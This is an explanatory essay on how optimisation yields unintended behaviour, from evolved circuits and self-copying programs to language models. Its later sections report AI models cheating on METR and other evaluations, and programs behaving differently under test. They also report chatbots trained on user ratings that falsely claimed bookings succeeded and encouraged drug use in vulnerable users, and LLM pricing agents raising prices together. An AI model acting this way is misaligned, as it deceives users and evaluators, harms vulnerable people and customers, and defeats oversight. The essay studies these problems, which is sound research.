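| Sampling bytes in the proportions the soup writes | 1.7 million |
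| Sampling instructions half the time | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The mix of bytes matters because most byte values do nothing. In the 2024 language, 64 random bytes contain only two or three instructions on average, too few for a copying loop. Bytes with the value 64 help because they make it easier for the two heads to start exactly one program's length apart.

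The comparison isn't entirely even, because the best sampling methods relied on people who knew which bytes were useful. Those methods also replaced all 64 bytes at every attempt, while an interaction in the soup typically changes only 1–2% of bytes before a takeover. When Knierim and colleagues changed 1% of the bytes at a time, choosing the new bytes in the soup's proportions, they needed 19 million programs, more than the soup did. With the best mix of bytes, they needed 990,000. The soup therefore works better than blind mutation, but someone who knows the language can easily do better than the soup without letting any programs interact.

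Programs must interact for a replicator to take over. Without interaction, they cannot overwrite each other, so a replicator remains a single program. In a further experiment, the researchers limited how far copying could combine pieces that had not been copied together before. Replicators still emerged, but they did not take over the soup.

### When solving problems pays

Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, investigated whether a soup could produce programs that calculate, not only ones that copy themselves. They used machine code for an emulated Z80, a real 8-bit processor. The 2024 experiments had already produced replicators in Z80 code without giving the programs a task.

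The population consists of 524,288 random 32-byte programs divided among 32 grids. Each grid has its own polynomial, a formula built from powers of a number *x*. Before a program can interact with a neighbour, the system tests it by giving it a value of *x* between 0 and 15, running it for up to 512 instructions and reading its output. A program that outputs the correct answer for three different values interacts with probability 1, minus a small deduction for the number of steps it used, while a program that fails interacts with probability 0.3.

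Replication and correct calculation emerged together over a million epochs. The test never copies a program, so a solution spreads only if the program that contains it can also copy itself. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so programs for the harder polynomials had to multiply using loops.

The earliest successful replicators copied themselves two bytes at a time and needed all 32 bytes to do it. As they spread, the number of solved polynomials fell because these replicators had no room left for calculation. Later replicators needed only a few bytes for copying because they used LDIR, a single Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory. After they took over, the number of solved polynomials rose again.

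When Cicala and colleagues removed the link between the test and interaction, LDIR replicators still took over, but more slowly. They tolerate random changes better than the earlier type, which gives them an advantage even without polynomials. When the researchers removed LDIR and two related instructions, programs that copied one byte at a time in a loop took over instead. Without the reward for calculating, that takeover was still incomplete after ten million epochs.

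A minority of programs came to behave differently during the test than during interactions. The register that held *x* during the test always contained zero during interactions. Some programs stopped early only if the register was nonzero, which saved steps in the test and left their copying intact. Nobody had planned for programs to use this register to distinguish the two situations.

As in Avida, solving hard problems depended on solving easier ones. Completely isolated grids solved nothing beyond first-order polynomials, in which *x* is not raised to any power above 1. The best results came when 5% of interactions involved a partner drawn from the whole population, which allowed solutions to easy polynomials to reach grids with harder ones.

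The experimenters created the pressure to calculate by choosing the polynomials, writing the test and giving an advantage to programs that passed it. The programs found their own way of copying, but this did not help them calculate. The population solved more of the hard polynomials when the researchers built copying into the system. The short LDIR replicators also depended heavily on the block-copy instruction that the Z80's designers had put into the chip.

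### Why an ordinary computer is a poor soup

The soups that produced replicators share several conditions:

- Programs can write to the memory that holds instructions, including a neighbour's.
- The system later runs whatever bytes have ended up there.
- Nonsense is mostly harmless. In the 2024 soup, bytes that are not instructions do nothing, and the Z80 emulator redirects every memory address to a place inside the joined pair.
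- A working replicator can be very short.
- The system tries millions of programs.

How readily replicators emerge depends heavily on the length of the shortest one. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried a variant of the language Forth in which a single byte can copy itself to the partner program. In almost every run, replicators that copied whole programs developed from that byte within 1,000 epochs.

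SUBLEQ lies at the other extreme. It has only one instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps elsewhere if the result is not positive, but with enough memory it can carry out any computation. The shortest replicator the team could write in it takes 60 bytes, and a modified version of the language allows one of 25 bytes. When the team placed one of these replicators in a soup, it often took over quickly, but when they started with random bytes, no replicator appeared in billions of executions.

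A byte has 256 possible values, so each additional byte that must have one particular value multiplies the expected number of random attempts by 256. Four fixed bytes take about 4.3 billion attempts, or about four seconds on a computer that makes a billion attempts a second. Eight fixed bytes would take the same computer almost 600 years, and 25 would take about 10⁶⁰ attempts. That last figure may overstate the difficulty for SUBLEQ, because some of the 25 bytes may be free to vary and other replicators may exist. But even if 17 of the bytes could take any value, finding the right values for the other eight would still take almost 600 years at that speed.

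A system can also rule out replication by keeping its programs apart. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) presents a cellular automaton, a row of cells that change according to fixed local rules. Its moving parts mark the cells they visit, and a part halts as soon as it enters a cell that another has marked. The automaton can perform any computation that a computer can, but the paper proves that no pattern in it can keep producing active copies of itself, so universal computation doesn't guarantee self-replication.

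Ordinary computers have a milder form of the same separation. The processor and operating system give each program its own area of memory and normally stop a program that tries to write outside it. They also usually prevent a program from overwriting its own instructions or running its data as code. On a laptop, these protections would stop much of what a random program does in the soup and produce an error message.

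A few bytes of machine code can make an operating system such as Linux duplicate the running program, so the length of self-copying code does not by itself protect ordinary computers. A loop that does this repeatedly, called a fork bomb, can bring a machine to a halt. But the system makes faithful copies and keeps each in its own memory, so they have little opportunity to vary or to overwrite other programs, and restarting the machine removes them all.

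Hardware faults also provide far fewer trials than a soup. Suppose 1,000 of a million processors are faulty, in line with the estimate by Mitra and colleagues, and each faulty one gives a wrong result every seven weeks. Together they would produce about 7,000 wrong results a year, while it took about 5 million programs to produce one replicator in the soup. Most of those wrong results would also be numbers in a calculation, which no other program would run as code.

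Computer viruses spread from one protected program to another through files and networks. But people write them, and Lenski and colleagues point out that, unlike the programs in Avida, viruses need direct intervention to mutate and evolve.

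## Can an optimiser build accidental features of its surroundings into its solution?

The Z80 programs that used a register to distinguish the test from an interaction relied on an accident of the experiment. Any optimiser can produce such a result, because it selects candidates only by their scores. Anything that affects a candidate during the measurement can affect its score, whether or not the designers intended it to. Suppose a search varies a bread recipe, bakes every version in the same oven and keeps the best loaf. If the oven runs 20 degrees hotter than its dial shows, the winning recipe will depend on that fault without mentioning it. Its baking time will be too short for an accurate oven, and the bread will come out pale.

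### A circuit without a clock

The best-known case is a hardware experiment in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996). Thompson used a reprogrammable chip with a 64 × 64 grid of small units called cells. The chip's memory determines what each cell computes and which neighbours it connects to, so writing new bits into the memory produces a different circuit. Thompson used only a 10 × 10 corner of the grid, whose configuration takes 1,800 bits to describe.

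The circuit had to distinguish two tones, 1 kHz and 10 kHz, by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock, because the circuit can time each wave, but Thompson gave it no clock and no components outside the chip. A signal crosses a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts more than 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

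The search went as follows:

1. Generate 50 random strings of 1,800 bits.
2. Load each string onto the chip, play the circuit five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measure its output voltage.
3. Give a higher score the more the average voltage differs between the two tones.
4. Copy the best string unchanged into the next generation. Make the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, often combining two of them, and flip an average of 2.7 bits in each.
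5. Repeat for 5,000 generations.

Each test took about five seconds, and the whole run took two to three weeks. The graded score was important. Thompson's earlier experiments, which checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, gave no credit for small improvements and failed.

The best of the first 50 circuits put out a constant 5 volts regardless of its input. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 3,500, its output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, though the last stray spikes didn't disappear until around generation 4,100.

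Digital designers follow rules that let them treat each cell as a logic gate that outputs either 0 or 1. The search was not bound by those rules and used whatever the transistors physically did. As a result, partway through the run, the output had waveforms that Thompson said would seem absurd to a digital designer.

### Cells connected to nothing

To find the working part of the circuit, Thompson first traced every path that could lead to the output, which eliminated about half of the cells and wires. He then had a program pick a cell at random, clamp its output to a constant 0 or 1, and measure the circuit again. If performance fell, the program removed the clamp. Otherwise, it left the clamp in place and tried another cell. Thompson ended up counting only 32 working cells.

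Some cells with no connecting path to the output were still necessary. Clamping one of those in the top-left corner had a small effect, such as a stray pulse or a short delay. Clamping another badly impaired the circuit's performance. No other cell used that cell's result, but two live connections passed through it.

Thompson offered two possible explanations: interaction through the power-supply wiring and electromagnetic coupling between neighbouring parts. Some retellings present the second as a finding. For example, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field, says that evolution had learned to use "some type of subtle electromagnetic coupling".

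Later tests partly explained the effect of the unconnected cells. The cells all lie on or beside the path of signals whose timing is critical. Changing the delays of those signals in a simulation had much the same effect as disturbing the cells, so the cells probably fine-tune the delays.

Whenever the input goes high, the circuit settles into a fixed state within about 20 nanoseconds and shows no detectable activity until the input drops again. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the drop, its output correctly reflects how long the input was high. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced this behaviour. The cause is unconfirmed, but Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, attribute the timing to a subtle analogue property of the chip, "possibly parasitic capacitance", which is the unintended storage of small amounts of charge in wiring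 and components.

### How much the circuit depended on its chip

Thompson also loaded the final population onto a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The previously best circuit lost about 7% of its score, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect. After 100 more generations there, performance was perfect again.

The chip had stayed within five degrees of 31.2 °C during evolution, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. When Thompson heated the chip to 43.0 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, the output for the faster tone began to drop briefly to 0 volts. When he cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for the slower tone began to jump briefly to 5 volts. Lehman and colleagues write that the circuit worked only at the laboratory's specific temperature, which makes it sound more fragile than Thompson found it to be.

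Other evolved circuits have been more fragile. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, evolved a pulse generator on a modern chip and loaded it onto three others of the same model. On two of them it produced no measurable output, and on the third it ran at a completely different frequency. The original stopped working when heated to 62 °C and recovered when it cooled. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* repeats the tone task and presents an evolved tone discriminator on a newer chip.

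As a remedy, Thompson proposed testing every candidate circuit on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supplied with different voltages. A circuit that relied on one chip's peculiarities would score badly on the others. He expected this to help but could not promise success, because no set of tests covers every combination of conditions.

### The circuit that became a radio

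An oscillator is a circuit that produces a regular repeating signal. A capacitor usually sets its timing, and low frequencies need large capacitors, which are hard to fit on a chip. Layzell wanted to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator without capacitors, using ten transistors on a board whose connections a computer could switch.

Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so a score for oscillation alone gave the search nothing to start from. Layzell therefore also rewarded the strength of the output, even if it was only noise. For signals above 60 Hz, the score was

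a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|),

where *a* is the strength of the output, *f* its average frequency and *k* a constant. The fraction compares the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings, so it is largest when the frequency is steady.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed only a weak signal with a rapidly changing frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were apparently amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory. The readings covered only two milliseconds, and the radio signals were steady enough over that time for the circuits to score well.

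A radio needs an aerial, but the circuits had not been given one, so they used the metal tracks on the board. These tracks were connected to an open switch, which let almost no current through. Many of the circuits that did not oscillate were so sensitive that their output voltage rose when someone brought a hand near them.

The real oscillators had accidental dependencies too. Some stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Reloading them made them work again, whether the iron was on or off, but only if the computer set the board's switches in the same order as before. Bird and Layzell suspected that this order left an electric charge that the circuit needed. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope measuring them as a path to ground, and they failed when somebody disconnected it.

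### Programs that behaved differently when tested

An optimiser can also exploit an accidental detail of an experiment that runs entirely in software. Lehman and colleagues describe an attempt to evolve neural networks that learned during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. Evolution produced high-scoring networks that ignored most of their sensory input. The experiment always alternated food and poison, so a network could eat correctly by reversing its last reward. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

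Charles Ofria had a harder time repairing his experiment in Avida, a platform for self-copying programs. He was studying how programs cope with high mutation rates and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, the system paused to measure the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

Copying speeds stayed level at first and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers, while the normal environment varied them. Some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received the test's numbers, so they passed the test and then copied quickly outside it.

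Ofria next gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment, but copying speeds still rose, though less. Programs now performed only some of the time the tasks that earned them extra speed. A program that did so half the time had an even chance of looking slow when measured, and could still run fast later. Ofria finally stopped the increase by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and removing any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

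Lehman and colleagues call this "playing dead", but a program can do it without any concept of a test. An instruction that makes copying depend on an input number is enough, as long as programs without that instruction are deleted more often.

These stories are first-hand accounts, but the editors chose them from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so they cannot show how often a search goes wrong this way. Lehman and colleagues think the most common source of surprise in their field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for.

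### Reward hacking in language models

One of their examples resembles a problem in current AI. A system called GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving them, and in one experiment it scored each candidate by comparing its output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and because of how the scoring program was written, every candidate then received a perfect score.

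Reward hacking means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. Developers now train many language models by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded actions more likely. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, many recent gains in reasoning came from rewarding results that a computer can check. If the check accepts a shortcut, training strengthens it just as it would an honest solution.

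Reward hacking also makes finished models hard to measure. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported on its attempt to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. It is not how long the model can keep running (eWEEK, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

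METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. METR defines cheating as any attempt to score better by exploiting faults in the test environment or by using methods that the task forbids. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
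|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with skill for exploiting a fault in the test. Leaving such attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark results and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. METR's agreement with OpenAI required the company to approve the post, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

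METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Cheating rates vary widely between models and between tests. IT Brew reports that rates on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, range from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. The security company Gray Swan tested models in 25 other scenarios, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 5.5's rate in those scenarios was 4.1%, less than half its CheatBench rate. METR believes the prompts and the exact wording of a task also affect how often a model cheats, so no single percentage describes a model's tendency to cheat.

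### The search and the thing it produces

When Thompson moved his best circuit to another part of the chip, its score fell by 7%. The circuit had no means of detecting the loss or trying a different arrangement, so it did not recover. The evolving population regained the lost 7% within 100 generations. If anything in the experiment had a goal in the weak sense, it was the search that had selected the circuit, because the search returned to a high score after a disturbance.

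The same holds for the other evolved cases. The 25 kHz target was part of the scoring formula, and nothing in the accidental radio represented it. When Ofria changed his test, Avida programs that already differed, or whose descendants came to differ, survived more often, but no individual program switched tactics.

With language models, the separation is less clear. METR tested a model after its training, and the model worked out its exploits during individual tasks. METR also observed it reasoning about the evaluation environment. A model that considers several ways to pass a test and picks the one it expects to work is doing some of the searching itself, and it has a goal in the strong sense for the length of that task. The goal may have come with the task, as a route planner's destination comes from the driver. Prompts and wording affect cheating, which fits that explanation, although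 a model with a lasting preference for high scores might respond to wording too.

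## Can a system built only to predict or set prices come to steer its surroundings?

A forecasting program only produces numbers, so it has fewer obvious ways to influence its own score than a language model that can run commands. But people act on forecasts, and their actions become the data used to judge the program or train its next version.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is about. In the paper's example, a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely and the prediction self-fulfilling. Predictions can also be self-refuting, as when drivers hear that a road will be jammed and enough of them avoid it to keep it clear.

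Textbook machine learning assumes that data come from a source the model does not affect. Perdomo and colleagues let the source depend on the model. If θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, D(θ) is the distribution of data that results when people act on that model's predictions. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures the model's error on one piece of data *z*. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data it brings about:

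PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over *z* drawn from D(θ).

An organisation rarely knows D(θ). It usually deploys a model, notices that the data have drifted, retrains on the new data, and repeats the process. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produced gives the same model.

Suppose a website forecasts attendance at a weekly dance class. Ten people come whatever it predicts, and the forecast attracts one more for every two people it predicts, so attendance averages 10 plus half the forecast. If the first forecast is 0, attendance averages 10, and the retrained forecast is 10. Average attendance then rises to 15, and further retraining takes it to 17.5, 18.75, 19.375 and on towards 20. When the forecast is 20, attendance also averages 20, so retraining no longer changes the forecast.

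If each predicted person attracted one real person, the forecast would rise by 10 in every round and never settle. If each attracted one and a half, it would go from 10 to 25 to 47.5, growing by more each round. A self-refuting forecast can fail to settle too. If each predicted person kept one real person away, the forecast would alternate between 0 and 10 forever.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if

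ε < γ/β.

- ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model. When θ changes by one unit, the distribution of the data moves by at most ε.
- γ is the least curvature of the loss around its minimum. A high value means that the data clearly favour one best model.
- β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change.

For squared error, which the dance class example uses, γ and β are both 2, so ε must be below 1, and here it is 0.5. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, which is also 0.5 here. Perdomo and colleagues also showed that if any one of the assumptions fails, retraining never converges in some cases.

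The website doubled the class from 10 people to 20, although nothing in it represents a larger class as something to aim for. The cycle of forecasting, attendance and retraining brings the class back to 20 after a disturbance, so the cycle has a goal in the weak sense. That goal is a by-product of fitting the latest data.

### Accuracy in one round and over many

With these numbers, the stable forecast is also the most accurate one available. That changes if the forecast affects how much attendance varies as well as its average. Suppose people who expect a crowd are less likely to drop out at the last minute, so that the variance of attendance is 100 − 2*f* for a forecast *f* of up to 50. The expected squared error is then

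(10 + *f*/2 − *f*)² + 100 − 2*f*.

The squared term is the error in the average, and the rest is random variation. Retraining still leads to a forecast of 20, where the expected error is 60, because the best forecast for any fixed set of past data is its average. If the forecast were 24, 22 people would attend on average, so it would be 2 too high. Its expected error would still be only 56, because attendance would vary less.

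If the website published 24, retraining would lower the forecast to 22, then to 21, and so on back towards 20. Each refit only fits the latest data, so it does not reward a forecast for having made the data easier to predict. A process that chose forecasts by their total error over many rounds would choose 24, and so would select for influence over the dancers.

How much there is to gain depends on how strongly people react. For suitable loss functions, Perdomo and colleagues proved that a stable model and the model with the lowest performative risk differ by at most 2*L*ε/γ, where *L* limits how fast the loss changes with the data, so the two nearly coincide when ε is tiny. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the two models can be far apart in other cases. They developed methods for minimising the performative risk directly, so some researchers do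 want a predictor that takes its own influence into account. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) says that minimising this risk improves accuracy but that its broader impact is poorly understood. The paper measures two effects, one of which is bias in the predictions, like the two extra dancers in the forecast of 24.

### When training rewards influence by accident

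Designers who think they are refitting a model each round may not realise that another part of the training compares results across rounds. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, looked for such cases. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a program's inputs caused by the program's own behaviour. A program has an incentive to cause such a shift whenever doing so would improve its score. The paper calls the incentive hidden if the program behaves as though it were absent.

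In one of two small tests, a program predicts two numbers that vary randomly around 0, so the correct prediction for both is 0. But if its prediction for one of them exceeds 0.5, the other number does not vary in the next round. A prediction just above 0.5 therefore adds about 0.25 to the squared error now but makes the other number easier to predict in the next round.

The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but it lowers the next round's reward by one point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues counted only the current round's reward in training, so the intended behaviour was to defect.

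Learners trained in the ordinary way passed both tests and almost never gave up present performance for later gains. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel, periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often did give up present performance for later gains, although the loss and the rewards had not changed.

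Selection explains much of this steering. A learner that made its environment easier a few rounds earlier scores better when learners are compared, so the selection process copies it. Large populations are more likely to contain such a learner, and short intervals between comparisons give the process more chances to copy it.

Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, also failed the second test in 10 of 30 runs, without any population, so comparison over time was not the only cause. These agents usually repeated their previous move, so an agent that cooperated had mostly cooperated the round before. Its records therefore linked cooperation with the better conditions that its earlier cooperation had created. The failures occurred only when the researchers gave the agents a particular starting state and one artificial memory. Without that setup, the agents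 always learned to defect.

To remedy this, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's sacrifice benefited the next learner to arrive in that copy. This "context swapping" brought the unwanted behaviour close to its level under ordinary training in both tests, but some populations of ten learners with very short intervals still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

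Context swapping failed in a third experiment, which simulated a news recommender with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article increased their interest in similar ones, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but readers' interests drifted faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60%. Krueger and colleagues had built the drift into the simulation, so the experiment cannot show that real recommenders change people's tastes. It does show that changing the training method can increase such drift even if the measure of success stays the same.

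### The Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski's story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" imagines a machine that will answer any question about the future. It appeared on the forum LessWrong in October 2019, which lists it under *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies*. The characters argue about whether a machine trained only for accuracy would come to manipulate people, and their argument goes roughly as follows:

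1. A machine rewarded for accuracy has an incentive to make the world easier to predict.
2. But training only adjusts the machine to fit past data better, so it does not reward the machine for influencing anybody.
3. Even so, the machine may settle on predictions that come true because it made them.
4. The machine may also contain parts that compete for influence over its answers, like traders in a prediction market, and a trader can profit by making a bet come true.
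5. The machine may therefore end up shaping people deliberately.

The second step holds for ordinary training, as the dance class and Krueger's unmodified learners show. Demski later wrote that he had been imagining something like gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model in small steps that reduce its error.

The mathematics of stable points supports the third step, but it doesn't imply that retraining moves toward the most predictable world. Suppose depositors empty a bank if the machine predicts a run and leave their money there otherwise. Both predictions are stable and perfectly accurate, and retraining will stay with whichever one it reaches first, even if that is the prediction of a run.

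The fourth step is much less secure. Krueger's population experiments show that copying whatever has scored well over time favors learners that influence their surroundings. But those were whole learners, each with its own environment. Gradient descent does not reward the parts of a single network separately, so the experiments give little reason to expect a market among those parts.

For the last step, the machine would also have to represent the effects of its own answers and make errors now in order to be more accurate later. A reader of the story objected that this contradicts the earlier steps. The objection is strong if gradient descent is the only process involved, because it would tend to remove those errors. It is weaker if developers also compare many versions of the machine after months of use and keep the best.

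John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, questioned whether a prediction machine like the Predict-O-Matic would model itself at all. It might know that a Predict-O-Matic exists and makes accurate predictions without recognizing that Predict-O-Matic as itself. This might not do much to prevent self-fulfilling prophecies. Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, argues that a belief in very accurate predictors could be enough to produce them.

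### Pricing programs that learn

A price, like a forecast, changes the conditions under which the next one is made. The two booksellers on Amazon used fixed rules that pushed each other's prices up. Other programs can reach high prices by learning from their profits instead.

In the best-known experiment, Calvano and colleagues (2020) had Q-learning programs repeatedly set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. Nobody told the programs to collude, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) likens the programs' strategies to a system of reward and punishment. If one program cut its price, the other responded with low prices for several rounds and then gradually raised them.

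Fish and colleagues used the same market, and its demand formula shows why punishment matters. Each of two firms pays 1 to make a unit. If they compete, each charges about 1.47 and earns about 22 per round. A single owner of both firms would charge about 1.92 and earn about 34 from each. If both firms charge 1.92 and one then cuts its price to 1.65, it earns about 41 that round, while its rival's earnings fall to about 19. The cut is profitable if the rival doesn't respond, but the firm earns less overall if the cut leads to a long period at 1.47.

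Critics doubted that Q-learning could do this in a real market because it needs long and costly training. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), among others, also argued that competitors could easily exploit it. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023) found that the outcome can change substantially if the programs are designed to account for the fact that lower prices sell more goods. High prices may therefore depend partly on how little information the designers give the programs.

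Some of these objections don't apply to language models, because they come already trained. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw up to 100 rounds of past prices and its own sales and profits, along with the plans and insights it had written in the previous round. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They did not mention collusion or retaliation, or reveal that the competitor was a program, and the agents could communicate only through their prices.

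The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One repeated that the agent should protect its profits. The other encouraged it to explore, including with risky or aggressive prices, and mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices rose above the competitive level with both versions, but they were clearly higher with the first, sometimes higher than a monopolist would choose. Agents with the first version also said, when asked, that a lower price sells more, so ignorance of this does not explain the difference.

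Fish and colleagues tested whether the agents' written plans affected their prices by returning to early rounds of finished runs and replacing an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agents then set substantially higher prices. Plans about undercutting led to lower prices. Most mentions of price wars in the original runs were about avoiding them, but only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned one at all, so concern about price wars can be only part of the explanation.

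A 2026 revision of the paper reports that the results also hold for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. All of these results come from simulated markets. Fish and colleagues cite research showing that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, but those firms may differ from others in many other ways.

These agents came closer to steering their surroundings than the dance class forecaster did. An agent wrote down an outcome to avoid, and changing that text changed its prices, which fits the strong sense of a goal. But the developers had supplied the larger goal of long-run profit, and an agent can hardly pursue that without considering how its rival will react. Nobody specified the intermediate goal of avoiding a price war, though, and that goal may be enough to harm customers. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that regulators and researchers worry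 about high prices that persist without direct communication between firms, as they did here.

### When the user is the source of the score

A chatbot that learns from its users' ratings can raise those ratings by giving better answers or by influencing the people who rate them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with simulated users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained for safety. In each round they collected conversations, marked the best with a thumbs up and the worst with a thumbs down from the simulated user, and trained the model on those marks.

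In one task, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error. Users could not see the error and tended to react badly when the chatbot mentioned it. After training, the chatbot often claimed the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In another task, users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to encourage them.

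Williams and colleagues then made only some users in the second task easy to exploit. Even when these were 2% of all users, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the others appropriate advice. A check on typical users would therefore miss the problem. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little or no deterioration either.

The experiment made the vulnerable users fairly easy to recognise. The researchers had another model write background descriptions suggesting that these users were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, while the other users came across as independent. Real users don't come with such descriptions, though they may reveal similar things in a long conversation. Small models produced the simulated ratings, so the ratings were only as realistic as those models could make them.

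Two remedies had limited success. Mixing safety examples into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbot's results on safety tests, which could mislead a developer. Having another model remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but the chatbot sometimes learned subtler forms of manipulation.

When Williams and colleagues gave the trained models a private space to reason in, some of the text looked like strategic manipulation. More often, it justified the action that training had rewarded. The targeting therefore does not prove that the chatbot represents approval as an outcome and plans how to get it, since a learned habit of agreeing with people who seem dependent would produce the same results.

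A model can also adapt to a score while its weights stay the same. In-context reward hacking is reward hacking that a model develops during use, from the text of its earlier attempts and their results. Suppose a model writes fundraising letters for a charity, sees how much each one raises, and uses that to revise the next. If alarming letters raise the most, its drafts may become more alarming and less accurate.

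*Honesty to Subterfuge* shows that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, can game a task's specification by repeatedly reflecting on it within one context, a behavior called in-context reward hacking. In earlier research, models edited their own reward function or altered checklists to look more successful after training on a series of tasks with exploitable scoring. The two OpenAI models didn't need that training. The feedback loop runs through the stored text instead of through new weights, so it ends when someone clears the text.

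### Could an adviser recommend becoming an agent?

One proposal for avoiding unwanted influence is to build systems that only give advice. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, called such a system a tool AI and distinguished it from an agent AI. According to *Tools versus agents*, a tool AI works out which action would maximise some quantity and shows the user the result, while an agent AI works out the action and also carries it out. Karnofsky compared a tool AI to Google Maps and said that it had "no motivations", in a passage quoted in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*.

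Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued that such a tool might still recommend its own conversion into an agent. A user might ask it for the best plan to achieve some goal with the money, energy and influence available. The tool is also one of the user's resources, perhaps the most capable one, so for almost any goal the best plan may be to turn it into an agent that pursues that goal. The conversion could be a side effect of the plan rather than an explicit step, or the plan could lead people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

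The argument holds even if the tool has no desire for freedom or survival. It assumes that the tool's search includes plans to turn it into an agent, so the tool must have a model of itself and of what it could do as an agent. A route planner compares only roads, so it will never propose changes to its own software. The argument also assumes that the tool ranks plans only by how well it predicts they will work. If the user asks for the best plan that keeps every decision in human hands, openly turning the tool into an agent no longer qualifies, though a plan that makes people depend on its advice still might.

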